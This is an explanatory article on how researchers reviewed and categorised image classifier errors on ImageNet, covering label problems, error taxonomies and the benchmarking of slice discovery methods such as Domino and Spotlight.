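If a model makes few enough errors, reviewers can read them all and avoid sampling error. By 2022 this was practical for ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes of one of the most accurate models of the time. Nearly half were not clear mistakes. Later relabelling suggests that such a review also misses many real mistakes, because the test scores them as correct.

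### One label for each photograph

ImageNet's validation set contains 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen equipment. Each photograph has one label, and top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which a model's first choice matches that label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) explains that the label usually reflects the search query that found the photograph rather than what stands out in it. One photograph labelled "barbershop" also shows a television, a vase and two kinds of clock. If a model answers "wall clock", the answer counts as wrong even though the photograph shows one.

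Multi-label accuracy gives credit for any class that reviewers have found in the image. In 2020 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues collected the predictions of 70 models on 20,000 of the photographs and had three experts judge each distinct prediction. About a fifth of the photographs had more than one valid label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced ReaL, a new set of labels for the whole validation set that allows several labels per image. The best models erred on about 9% of images by the ReaL labels, compared with 11% by the original ones. Human raters judged some of the remaining "mistakes" to be correct or impossible to decide.

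### Five reviewers and 676 mistakes

Vasudevan and colleagues studied ViT-3B, a neural network with three billion parameters. Its top-1 accuracy was 89.5%, and its multi-label accuracy on Shankar's photographs was 96.3%. In 221 of its 676 apparent mistakes, it gave an answer that none of the earlier models had given, so nobody had yet judged whether that answer was right.

The five researchers served as the panel. Each examined all 221 new answers and voted on whether the answer was correct, unclear or wrong, and whether the original label was faulty. When they disagreed, they met to discuss the image, and those in the minority argued their case before a final vote. The majority decided, and a tie counted as "unclear". The discussions changed outcomes because sometimes only one panellist had spotted the decisive evidence. In one photograph, ViT-3B had labelled a yellow car as a taxi, although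 only the car's colour suggested one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and found pictures of its taxis with the same car model and licence plate design.

This first round removed 140 of the 221. In a second round, the panel categorised the remaining 536 mistakes and removed another 158, overturning its own earlier verdicts or those of the 2020 experts. The two rounds removed 298 of the 676 mistakes (44%) and left 378, which raised ViT-3B's multi-label accuracy to 97.9%. (The paper's flow chart gives 294 and 382.) More than half of the removals came in the second round, so a third round would probably have changed a few more verdicts.

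Vasudevan and colleagues summarise the 298 as mistakes that proved correct. This slightly favours the model, because the group also includes unclear answers and photographs with faulty labels. The review tool showed the panellists the model's answer and its confidence, which may have made them more willing to accept that answer.

### What the 378 mistakes had in common

The panel devised four categories after reading many of the mistakes.

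| Category | Share | What the image shows | ViT-3B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 64.0% | A wall clock | Sundial |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary | 14.3% | A chinchilla, which has no ImageNet class | Hamster |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | A desk with a mouse and a monitor | Desktop computer |
| Non-prototypical | 7.9% | An unusual-looking stove | Hamper |

The two fine-grained categories, in which the model confuses similar things, make up 78.3% of the mistakes. The panel rated 40.7% of the mistakes as "major", meaning that a person who knows the class definitions would find them obviously wrong. Calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle is a major mistake, while calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees, another breed of large white dog, is minor.

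Of the four category names, only "spurious correlation" implies a cause: that ViT-3B relied on a shortcut, answering "desktop computer" because of the objects around the place where a computer would be. The panel inferred this from the photographs. It didn't remove the monitor and run the model again, a kind of test researchers have since applied to chest X-rays. The category also includes answers that resemble nothing in the image, for which a shortcut is only one possible explanation.

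The panel looked for pairs of classes that ViT-3B confused repeatedly and found no consistent pattern. All but a handful of the confused pairs occurred only once or twice, so cleaning up the training data for a few classes would fix few of the mistakes. A random sample of 50 errors, unlike the complete review, could not have shown that repeated confusions were rare, because nearly every pair would appear only once in the sample even if some pairs were fairly common.

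To see whether the results held elsewhere, the panel turned to ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original. ViT-3B made over 900 unreviewed errors on it, too many to read, so the panel examined a sample of 100. Of these, 47 were not real errors. With a sample of this size, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 37% to 57%, which is consistent with the 44% on ImageNet. The other 53 fell into the four categories in proportions similar to those on ImageNet, and 41.5% were major. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the two datasets, but with only 53 errors they could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Models score lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, and *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of that drop to ImageNetV2 having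 more images with several valid labels.

The panel then reviewed a second model, Greedy Soups, which averages the weights of several trained networks. After the corrections made for ViT-3B, Greedy Soups had 341 apparent errors, not many fewer than ViT-3B's 378. But 198 of its answers were new to the panel, and 92 of these proved correct or had problematic labels, which left Greedy Soups with 249 errors. The first round of corrections had therefore made ViT-3B look better relative to Greedy Soups than it was, because the panel had reviewed ViT-3B's mistakes first.

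### Mistakes that count as successes

The panel reviewed every recorded mistake but no recorded successes, so it could not catch wrong answers that matched wrong labels, a limitation Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge. The 2020 experts had already judged the predictions of 70 models, so a wrong label could go unnoticed only if every model repeated it. But models trained on similar data often make the same errors. For example, one ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost identical. If the training photographs contain the same mix-up, models can learn to repeat it.

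Estimating how many mistakes this kind of review misses requires relabeling the images regardless of which ones models got wrong. Volkov and colleagues did this for all 50,000 images. They trained seven annotators, who drew a box around every prominent object that belonged to an ImageNet class. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

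Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, used labels from an earlier stage of the relabelling, which covered 625 classes and 31,250 images. They report how often models were correct by the old labels, by the new ones, and by both. For EVA-02, the most accurate model they tested, these figures give the following breakdown.

| | Correct by new labels | Wrong by new labels |
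|---|---|---|
| Correct by old label | 84.4% | 5.8% |
| Wrong by old label | 5.7% | 4.2% |

EVA-02's accuracy is 90.1% by the old labels and 90.0% by the new ones, but well over half of its errors under the new labels are on images it got right under the old ones. These images are 5.8% of the total, shown in the top right of the table. Reviewers who read every mistake recorded under the old labels would never see them. They would look at only 9.9% of the images, excuse more than half of those, and conclude that EVA-02 was 95.8% accurate.

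The gap in the 2022 review was probably smaller, since it started from multi-label annotations rather than single labels. The new labels aren't perfect either. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that on 14% of images they disagree with ReaL about whether the original label is right. But Guo's own measurements point to a gap of similar size. A typical supervised classifier trained on ImageNet's labels repeated the wrong label, and so was counted as correct, on about 47% of the mislabelled images, or roughly 5% of the whole validation set.

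Guo also measured how much correcting only the recorded mistakes inflates a score. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of images that an earlier model had failed to classify, about half of them from ImageNet. When Guo added the newly found classes to the accepted answers for that half but kept the original labels, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only classes present in the image, accuracy on the images that contained any such class rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. Most of the eight-point gain disappeared because the stricter scoring also removed credit for answers that matched wrong labels.

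The share of recorded mistakes caused by the labels also depends on the model. Volkov and colleagues found that the new labels raised the measured accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that also processes images, from 72.5% to 77.6% on images with at least one valid class. EVA-02, which was trained to reproduce ImageNet's labels, gained only 0.05 points. The 44% that Vasudevan and colleagues reported for ViT-3B therefore cannot be assumed to hold for other models.

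In a set of difficult images where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, the annotators adopted its answer, wholly or as an additional label, about half the time. Volkov and colleagues concluded that nobody can label a dataset this large correctly in one pass, since many problems with the class definitions appear only during the work. They are now having annotators revisit images with language models' predictions beside them. This should catch many remaining errors, but is less likely to catch those that the annotators and the models share.

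### A test set made of failures

Vasudevan and colleagues built a new test, ImageNet-Major (or ImageNet-M), from some of the worst mistakes. They ran three other models on the 155 images on which ViT-3B had made a major mistake. They kept the 68 on which at least three of the four models made a major mistake, then checked the labels again by hand.

ViT-3B scores 0% on this test by construction, although its multi-label accuracy on the original images is 97.9%. Most older networks, going back to AlexNet from 2012, get between 10 and 25 of the 68 right. They are much worse at recognising images, but these images were not selected from their mistakes. Of the four models used to select the images, the one with the lowest multi-label accuracy (94.2%) gets the most right, 24.

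A score on ImageNet-Major therefore does not estimate how often a model makes major mistakes. Images that ViT-3B classified correctly could not be selected, so no weighting can recover a rate for ImageNet as a whole. The mix of mistakes also differs, with spurious correlations accounting for 15 of the 68 images (22%) compared with 13.8% of all ViT-3B's mistakes. The set is also too small to give precise scores. A fine-tuned CoCa model classified 42 of the images correctly (62%), with a 95% interval from about 49% to 73%.

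The set is more useful for examining individual mistakes than for ranking models. Vasudevan and colleagues point out that a model with 40 correct answers and only minor mistakes might be preferable to one with 55 correct and 13 major mistakes. They recommend that developers look at each mistake, check that it is one, and judge its severity.

Checking the labels matters especially when models' failures determine which images go into a test, because models are marked wrong much more often on mislabelled images than on correctly labelled ones. Guo ran 66 supervised classifiers on the validation set and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the annotators, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. The formula behind this is another use of Bayes' theorem:

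share of wrong labels among the selected images = π × c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the fraction of mislabelled images selected, and f is the fraction of all images selected. Guo's counts imply that the selection kept about 21% of the mislabelled images but only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones, or 3.7% overall. The share of wrong labels among the selected images is then 11.1% × 21% / 3.7%, roughly the 61% observed. Only 11% of the selected images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no model named anything present, which is the kind of image a hard test needs.

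This affects some published test sets more than others. According to the new labels, none of the answers the test accepts is correct for 32% of the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard. ImageNet-A, another set of images that models failed on, seems no worse than ImageNet. In a small check, one annotator found that about 10% of ImageNet-A's labels were wrong. After the models had failed, people picked out clear pictures of single objects for the set, which probably helped.

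### Sorting the errors of 962 models

A panel of five can't review the errors of hundreds of models, and another panel might sort the same errors differently. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2023), Peychev, Müller and colleagues turned the 2022 categories into rules for a program and applied the program to 962 models. For each apparent error, the program tries the rules in a fixed order, from the least to the most severe explanation, and stops at the first that fits.

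| Step | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overlapping classes | The answer means the same as the label or includes it | "Tusker" for an African elephant |
| 2. Missing label | The answer is another valid label for the image | "Barn" for an ox beside a barn |
| 3. Fine-grained | The answer and a valid label are in the same group of similar classes | "Cornet" for a French horn |
| 4. Out of vocabulary | The image seems to show something similar to the answer that has no class | "Rock beauty" for another tropical fish |
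| 5. Non-prototypical | The 2022 panel listed the image as unusual for its class | "Perfume" for an odd-looking whistle |
| 6. Spurious correlation | The answer and a valid label often appear together in other images | "Ski" for a ski mask in the Alps |
| 7. Model failure | No rule fits | |

Errors that fit the first two rules are not really errors, and the program removes them. For the third rule, the researchers sorted most of the 1,000 classes by hand into 161 superclasses, which are groups of classes that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. For the fourth, the program uses embeddings to find the ten training images most similar to the misclassified image. If any of them has a label in the same superclass as the model's answer, the image probably shows something of that kind. The program then compares the image with the names of related things, only some of which are ImageNet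 classes. If the best match is not a class, the program classifies the error as out of vocabulary.

For ViT-3B's 378 mistakes, the program's totals can be compared with the panel's.

| | Panel | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 224 |
| Out of vocabulary | 54 | 49 |
| Non-prototypical | 30 | 12 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 31 |
| Model failure | n/a | 62 |

The panel and the program disagreed more than the totals show. They both classified only seven of the same mistakes as spurious correlations. Peychev and colleagues report 73% agreement, but this falls to 61% when the 62 model failures they left out are included. They also reviewed the 85 mistakes that the panel and the program had explained differently, and thought the panel was clearly right in only 32 cases, though they were judging their own program.

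The order of the rules affects each category's share of the errors. The program takes its list of non-prototypical images from the panel, yet it puts only 12 of the panel's 30 in that category. Earlier rules had already placed 15 of the others elsewhere, 13 as fine-grained and two as out of vocabulary. If the program checked the panel's list first, the non-prototypical count could rise from 12 to as many as 27, and fine-grained errors could fall from 224 to 211, with no change in the model, the images or the definitions. Rule order had the same effect on the mathematics errors that Beesetty sorted. The order that Peychev and colleagues chose is defensible, but it makes their charts show the mildest available explanation for each error, which may not be the cause.

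Errors that no rule explains aren't necessarily severe, though Peychev and colleagues regard them as especially so. The comparison with the panel gives a reason to doubt their view, because the panel had put 39 of the 62 model failures in one of the two fine-grained categories. Some of these may still be serious mistakes, but others may just involve similar classes that the 161 superclasses fail to group together.

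Across the 962 models, the share of unexplained errors falls as accuracy rises, and for the best models the rules explain up to 85% of multi-label errors. Because the same rules classify every model's errors, this trend is more informative than a comparison between two panels would be. But the panel had reviewed all the new answers from only two models. For the others, a correct answer that nobody had given before still counts as an error. The non-prototypical rule also covers only images that those two models got wrong.

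Researchers have since used language models for this kind of sorting. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) examined 124 shortcuts found in models that process images and text. It used GPT-4.5 to sort them into finer types, such as objects that often appear together and misleading backgrounds, and people reviewed the model's choices. Only two of the 124 involved the positions of objects. Sorting shortcuts by type doesn't by itself test whether they caused the errors.

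### Describing the successes as well

To calculate error rates and not just shares of errors, someone has to describe the images that models get right too. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, did this for all 50,000 validation images. Annotators compared each image with three typical images of its class and chose from 16 ways in which it might differ, such as pose, background, texture or an object blocking the view. For most of the analysis, the researchers kept only the main difference for each image. They then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

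error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / overall error rate = P(factor | error) / P(factor)

A ratio of 1 means the model does no worse on these images than on others. Pose is the main difference in about 30% of the images, and texture in only 0.6%. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the ratio is around 0.75 for pose and 2.5 for texture, so pose would be the main difference in about 22% of its errors and texture in 1.4%. ResNet-50 does better than average on images with unusual poses, but someone who read only its errors would see them about 16 times as often as unusual textures and might think pose was its main weakness.

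Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 repeatedly, varying only the random seed and how strongly they distorted the training images. Stronger random changes to colour made the model relatively better on images that differed in colour or were darker, but relatively worse on those that differed in pose. Experiments like this show how a change in training affects performance on each group of images, which a taxonomy of existing errors can't do.

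The error ratios have their own weaknesses. The "typical" images were those that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence, so the factors describe how an image differs from those that are easy for one model. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues scored the original labels against ReaL as if they were a model's answers, the labels did badly on the same factors as the models. Some of the models' apparent trouble with texture or unusual breeds may therefore come from wrong labels. Recalculating the ratios with the 2026 labels would show how much of it does.

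## Finding weak groups of inputs automatically

ImageNet-X required annotators to describe every image, and it could give error rates only for the factors on their list. Slice discovery methods are algorithms that look for groups of inputs with high error rates and don't need such descriptions. The best known, Domino, recovered about a third of the high-error groups that its developers had planted in a large test. A developer can't infer from that figure what share of a real model's weaknesses Domino would find.

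A slice discovery method starts from a trained classifier and a set of inputs with their correct labels. It returns several slicing functions, ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on. Each takes an input and its label and gives 1 if the input belongs to a certain group and 0 if it doesn't. Eyuboglu and colleagues count the result as a success if, for every true weak slice S, at least one slicing function ψ satisfies

P(S = 1 | ψ = 1) > β

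More than a fraction β of the inputs in the group must belong to the true slice. In the post office example, the method would receive the images of the digits, the correct readings and the machine, but no information about upstrokes. With β at 0.8, it would succeed if more than 80% of the envelopes in one of its groups were upstroke envelopes.

This definition is lenient. A group of ten upstroke envelopes would pass even if the other 290 were scattered elsewhere and the method also returned a thousand useless groups. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) therefore also require the matching groups to cover a minimum fraction of the true slice, and they count groups that match no true slice as false discoveries.

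A group also needs to be coherent, meaning that its members fit one description a person can understand. Grouping all the misread envelopes together gives an error rate of 100% but doesn't help the engineer find what to fix. Coherence isn't enough on its own, because a coherent group, such as all the envelopes from Leeds, may have no higher an error rate than the rest.

### Searching tables and clustering embeddings

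The problem is easiest when the data is a table, because the columns supply the descriptions. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built Slice Finder for this case. They tried it on census records of 30,000 people, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Slice Finder begins with slices defined by one condition, such as "education = doctorate". It compares the model's average loss L in the slice (a penalty that grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer) with its average loss on everyone else:

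effect size = √2 × (L_slice − L_rest) / √(σ²_slice + σ²_rest)

Here σ² is the variance of the losses, so the effect size measures the gap relative to how much losses vary. Slice Finder reports a slice if its effect size exceeds a threshold and the gap is statistically significant. It adds further conditions only to slices that didn't qualify, so it reports broad slices before narrow ones. In the census data, it reported slices for married people (14,065 records, effect size 0.58) and for people with a capital gain of exactly $3,103 (94 records, effect size 0.87).

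Photographs have no columns to group them by, so researchers turned to embeddings, in which similar images lie close together. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes GEORGE, a method that takes the numbers in the classifier's last layer before its output, compresses them to a few dimensions and clusters the images of each class separately. In a classifier of skin lesions, for example, harmless lesions photographed beside a brightly coloured patch lay apart from other harmless lesions, although no label recorded the patches. Sohoni and colleagues then retrained their models to do as well as possible on the worst cluster. This cut the error rate on the worst true subclass by 22% on average, compared with 51% for retraining with the true subclass labels.

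*The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) presents a method that searches the embedding space for one region where the average loss is as high as possible, rather than dividing up the whole dataset. Each input gets a weight that is 1 at the region's centre and falls to 0 at its edge. The weights must total at least a set minimum, such as 2% of the dataset's size, or the region would shrink to the few worst errors. To find another region, the method lowers the losses of the inputs it has already covered and searches again.

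D'Eon and colleagues applied Spotlight to a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, using 20,000 Amazon reviews. The first region Spotlight found contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had been trained only on English. The individual reviews with the highest losses were nearly all mislabelled, such as a four- or five-star review complaining about a worthless CD. An analyst who read only the highest-loss reviews would have found the labelling errors but missed the model's problem with Spanish.

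PlaneSpot, a method by Plumb and colleagues, compresses the classifier's last layer to two numbers per image and adds the classifier's confidence as a third. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, which treats the data as several overlapping clouds, each dense at its centre and thinner further out. PlaneSpot ranks the clouds by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, so a group must be weak and reasonably large to rank first.

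### How Domino works

With the image methods described so far, a person has to work out what the members of a group have in common. Domino also proposes a description of each group, using CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. One network embeds images and the other embeds text in the same space, so that a photograph of a racing car lies near the words "racing car". For chest X-rays and brain recordings, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar pairs of networks on the medical data and doctors' reports.

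Domino then fits a mixture model to three things: each image's embedding z, its true label y and the classifier's prediction ŷ. The model assumes that every image belongs to one of 25 clusters. Each cluster has its own cloud of embeddings and its own probabilities for each label and each prediction. Domino adjusts all of these to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

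where i runs over the images and j over the clusters Sⱼ. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with the embedding.

Suppose one cluster contains mostly car interiors, for which the classifier predicts "no car" 90% of the time, and another contains street views of cars, for which it predicts "no car" 10% of the time. The clusters are equally large and every image has the label "car", so only the embedding and the prediction help tell the clusters apart. Suppose the classifier misses a street view whose embedding is 1,000 times as probable in the street cluster as in the interior cluster. The wrong prediction is nine times as probable in the interior cluster, so the odds that the image belongs with the interiors are 9^γ to 1,000.

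| γ | Odds (interiors to street views) | The missed street view goes with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | Street views |
| 1 | 9 to 1,000 | Street views |
| 3 | 729 to 1,000 | Street views, narrowly |
| 10 | 3.5 million to 1 | Interiors |

At a low γ, the clusters are coherent but mix errors with correct answers. At a high γ, the missed street view joins the missed interiors, and any interior that the classifier recognised moves to the street cluster for the same reason. The interior cluster then consists almost entirely of errors, but its images no longer share one subject. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 and suggest lowering it if the groups look incoherent. A γ of 10 is less extreme than it looks, because real embeddings contain up to 128 numbers after compression and can favour one cluster by far more than 1,000 to 1.

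Domino returns the clusters with the largest gap between the distributions of true labels and predictions. A cluster with equal numbers of false alarms and misses would show no gap, even if every prediction in it were wrong. To avoid such mixtures, Domino starts fitting from clusters that each contain a single combination of label and prediction.

Domino describes a cluster by averaging the embeddings of its members, subtracting the average embedding of their class, and returning the closest phrase from a list. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for car interiors might be "car". For ImageNet, the list was "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most common words on Wikipedia. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a post by Domino's developers, describes using Domino to test how well a standard ImageNet classifier detects cars. Two of the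 groups suggested that the classifier does poorly on racing cars and on cars photographed from the inside. These are hypotheses about where the classifier fails, because the phrases come from CLIP, which has no information about why it fails.

The error rate of a returned group can also mislead. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If a method returns only the other 10%, a developer may conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. A high γ makes this more likely.

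### Planting weak slices to count the misses

Before Domino, researchers mostly judged slice discovery methods by looking at a few groups and deciding whether they made sense. This can't reveal what a method has missed, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's weak slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore manipulated datasets so that a classifier trained on them would probably do badly on a known slice, and kept the cases where its accuracy there was at least ten points lower.

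They planted one kind of slice for each of the three common causes in their survey. For a rare slice, they reduced a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class. For a correlated slice, they made the label correlate with another attribute, such as birds with sky, so that the classifier would fail on skies without birds. For a noisy slice, they mislabeled between 1% and 30% of a subclass. This produced 1,235 settings, each with its own dataset, classifier and one or more known slices.

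| | Rare | Correlated | Noisy labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| Brain recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

For each group a method found, the Domino paper took the ten images assigned most confidently and calculated what fraction belonged to the planted slice. The method's score was the highest of these fractions. By this measure, Domino recovered 36% of the slices, and earlier methods recovered at most 23%. According to the paper's summary, Domino also named the slice exactly in 35% of settings. The detailed results, which cover only natural images, give 35% for rare slices, 41% for correlated ones and 39% for noisy ones. The right name was among the top ten phrases about half the time.

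This test can be unfair to a method, because a trained classifier may also have unplanned weaknesses, and a method that finds one of those instead gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added 1,603 settings with synthetic models, which don't process the images. For natural images, a synthetic model is right 40% of the time inside the planted slice and 75% of the time outside it. Its errors outside the slice are scattered at random, so the planted weakness should be the only one to find. Methods generally scored higher in these settings, partly for this reason and partly because the planted weaknesses were more severe.

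The benchmark also shows which parts of Domino matter. With trained classifiers on natural images, CLIP's embeddings did no better than those of BiT, a network trained on images alone, but both beat the classifier's own last layer, which GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot use, by nearly 15 points of precision. On rare and noisy slices, the mixture model had an average precision of 64%, about twice that of the next best method. But on correlated slices in natural images, which make up 42% of the benchmark, it did worse than simply sorting the images into groups by true label and prediction. If a classifier has learned to associate sky with birds, for example, the group of images where it wrongly predicted "bird" will already consist largely of empty skies.

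The 36% would therefore change with the mix of settings, which reflects what was convenient to plant in the datasets. Developers can't use it to estimate what share of a model's unknown weaknesses Domino will find. The planted slices also come from attributes that somebody had already thought to label, such as blond hair. People often mention such attributes in captions, which makes them easy for CLIP to represent, but developers most need help finding weaknesses that nobody has thought of. Estimating the share found would require a random sample of real weak slices, and no list of them exists to sample from. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that Domino could give developers a false sense of security, and advise them to keep running ordinary evaluations on representative test sets.

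Plumb and colleagues found further reasons for caution. They generated simple images of coloured shapes, mislabelled those with certain combinations of features, and trained classifiers on them to detect squares. The classifiers were right on about 99% of images without these combinations and almost none with them, so all the weak slices, one to three per classifier, were known. They also planted weaknesses in classifiers of real photographs, but had to lower the matching thresholds from 80% to 50% for these.

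| | Slices found, synthetic images | False discoveries, synthetic images | Slices found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |

All the methods did much worse on photographs, even with the easier thresholds, and Domino overtook Spotlight. The methods also did worse when a classifier had more weak slices, often because they merged several slices into one group. Real models probably have many weaknesses, but according to Plumb and colleagues, earlier benchmarks, including Domino's, tested only classifiers with a single planted one.

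### Groups that look weak by chance

A search through many groups will turn up some that look weak by luck. Chung and colleagues point out that with eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, and Slice Finder may run thousands of tests.

Clustering has the same problem. Suppose a model gets 10% of images wrong regardless of what they show, and an algorithm divides 2,500 images into 25 groups of 100 without looking at the errors. The groups' error rates will have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the worst group will typically have an error rate of about 16%. A developer might spend a week trying to fix that group and then find that the model's error rate on new images of the same kind is 10%.

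Slice Finder handles this with a method called α-investing, which starts with a budget of allowable error, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries to at most a fraction α of the expected number of all discoveries. Better-known corrections are awkward for an interactive search because they need the number of tests in advance or become too strict as that number grows.

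A correction of this kind works for tables because conditions such as "education = doctorate" are defined before anyone looks at the errors. Spotlight and Domino use the errors to decide where a group begins and ends, so a significance test on the same data is too favourable to them. The remedy is to check each group on data not used to find it. Even this can fail if membership depends on the model's prediction. A Domino cluster formed at a high γ will contain many errors in new data too, and so look weak again. It is safer to write a description of the group, collect new images that fit it, and measure the error rate on those. Plumb and colleagues propose such a test, in which a person looks at a group and describes it, for example as "zebras outside", and researchers then measure the classifier's performance on a new sample of zebras outside.

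The low false discovery rates in the experiments on coloured shapes are inconclusive, because those classifiers made almost no errors outside the planted slices that could have formed a false group. Plumb and colleagues couldn't calculate false discoveries for photographs, because the full list of weak slices is unknown.

### When the embedding lacks the cause of the errors

A clustering method can separate images only by what the embedding represents. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that this is a serious flaw. Training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as the grain in images from a particular scanner. If that variation still causes errors, clustering the network's embeddings may not reveal it.

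Halimi and colleagues grouped X-rays by their frequency spectrum, which shows how much of an image is broad shading and how much is fine detail or noise. The classifiers were trained on images from one dataset and used to detect three lung conditions in images from four datasets. The researchers measured performance by the probability that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. This probability varied more between spectral groups than between random groups of the same sizes and with the same proportion of ill patients, sometimes nearly twice as much.

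The comparison rules out chance but not other explanations. The images came from different hospitals, and spectral groups may partly separate hospitals, which a developer could do with a metadata column. Halimi and colleagues also clustered the three unfamiliar datasets one at a time and usually found a group with much lower performance, but the worst of several groups will always be below average. Beating random groups also doesn't show that embeddings would have missed these failures. Showing that would require comparing both kinds of clustering on the same X-rays.

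Sohoni and colleagues had already partly answered the objection by arguing that the variation that causes errors can't disappear completely from a classifier's last layer. The classifier's prediction depends only on the numbers in that layer, so if two subclasses of the same class had identical distributions there, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A subclass with a higher error rate must therefore be at least partly separable from the rest, and the larger the gap in error rates, the more separable it must be.

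This argument is sound but doesn't guarantee much. The subclass may be separated only in that a larger share of it lies on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary, mixed in with other errors, and a clustering algorithm could easily miss that. The argument also applies only to the classifier's own last layer. CLIP wasn't trained on the classifier's task and may not represent scanner grain at all. In the benchmark, the classifier's own layer was much worse than CLIP for finding rare and noisy slices but nearly as good for correlated ones, probably because a classifier that relies on the sky to detect birds has to represent the sky. So a developer who suspects a shortcut could reasonably cluster the classifier's own embeddings, and try the frequency spectrum if the suspected cause is the equipment.

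### Text classifiers

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar benchmark for text and a new method, Edisa. The benchmark covers nine datasets, on tasks such as judging grammar, sentiment and toxicity, with three language models trained on each. Edisa resembles Domino but replaces the true label with the difference between that label and the model's predicted probabilities, which distinguishes confident mistakes from narrow ones.

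Hua and colleagues fitted each method on labelled texts and then, without showing it the labels of the held-out texts, used it to flag those the model would probably get wrong. They compared the flagged texts with the texts on which the model was least confident and with a random selection.

| Share of selected texts that the model got wrong | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63% | 57% | 51% |
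| Domino | 51% | 47% | 38% |
| Lowest confidence | 51% | 50% | 47% |
| Random | 31% | 32% | 18% |

Domino did no better than picking the texts on which the model was unsure. The comparison is a little unfair to Domino, because the confidence and random selections were the same size as Edisa's, while Domino often flagged more texts, in one extreme case 3,159 to Edisa's 152. Still, a developer who only wants to know which answers to distrust may not need slice discovery.

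Its main advantage should be that it explains the errors, but the evidence for this is weaker. When Hua and colleagues planted a known linguistic feature among the errors, such as negation or a long sentence, Edisa and Domino grouped the affected texts almost equally well, with F1 scores of 29% and 28%. For real errors, the benchmark checks 38 features and links a feature to a group if it is significantly more common inside the group than outside, at the 5% level. One of the benchmark's scores is the proportion of features linked to at least one group. Without a correction for multiple tests, an irrelevant feature would have up to a 64% chance of being linked to at least one of 20 groups, so high scores are hard to interpret.

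### Newer methods

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) ties the description of a group more closely to the model. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The method changes the concepts one at a time to find which most affect the prediction, then clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

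Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets, each with two known weak slices. The table gives the precision among the top ten members for models that learned the concepts first and then the classes.

| | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 78% | 72% | 22% | 20% | 5% |
| Faces | 92% | 63% | 49% | 55% | 0% |
| Cats and dogs | 82% | 70% | 83% | 60% | 20% |
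| Sums of two digits | 95% | 44% | 17% | 50% | 5% |

On the bird photographs, CB-SLICE was only slightly ahead of Domino when Konforti and colleagues counted the top ten members of the matching groups. When they counted all the members, 70% of CB-SLICE's belonged to the true slice, compared with only 17% of Domino's. A developer who looked at only the top ten images in Domino's group would greatly overestimate how many of the rest belonged to the slice.

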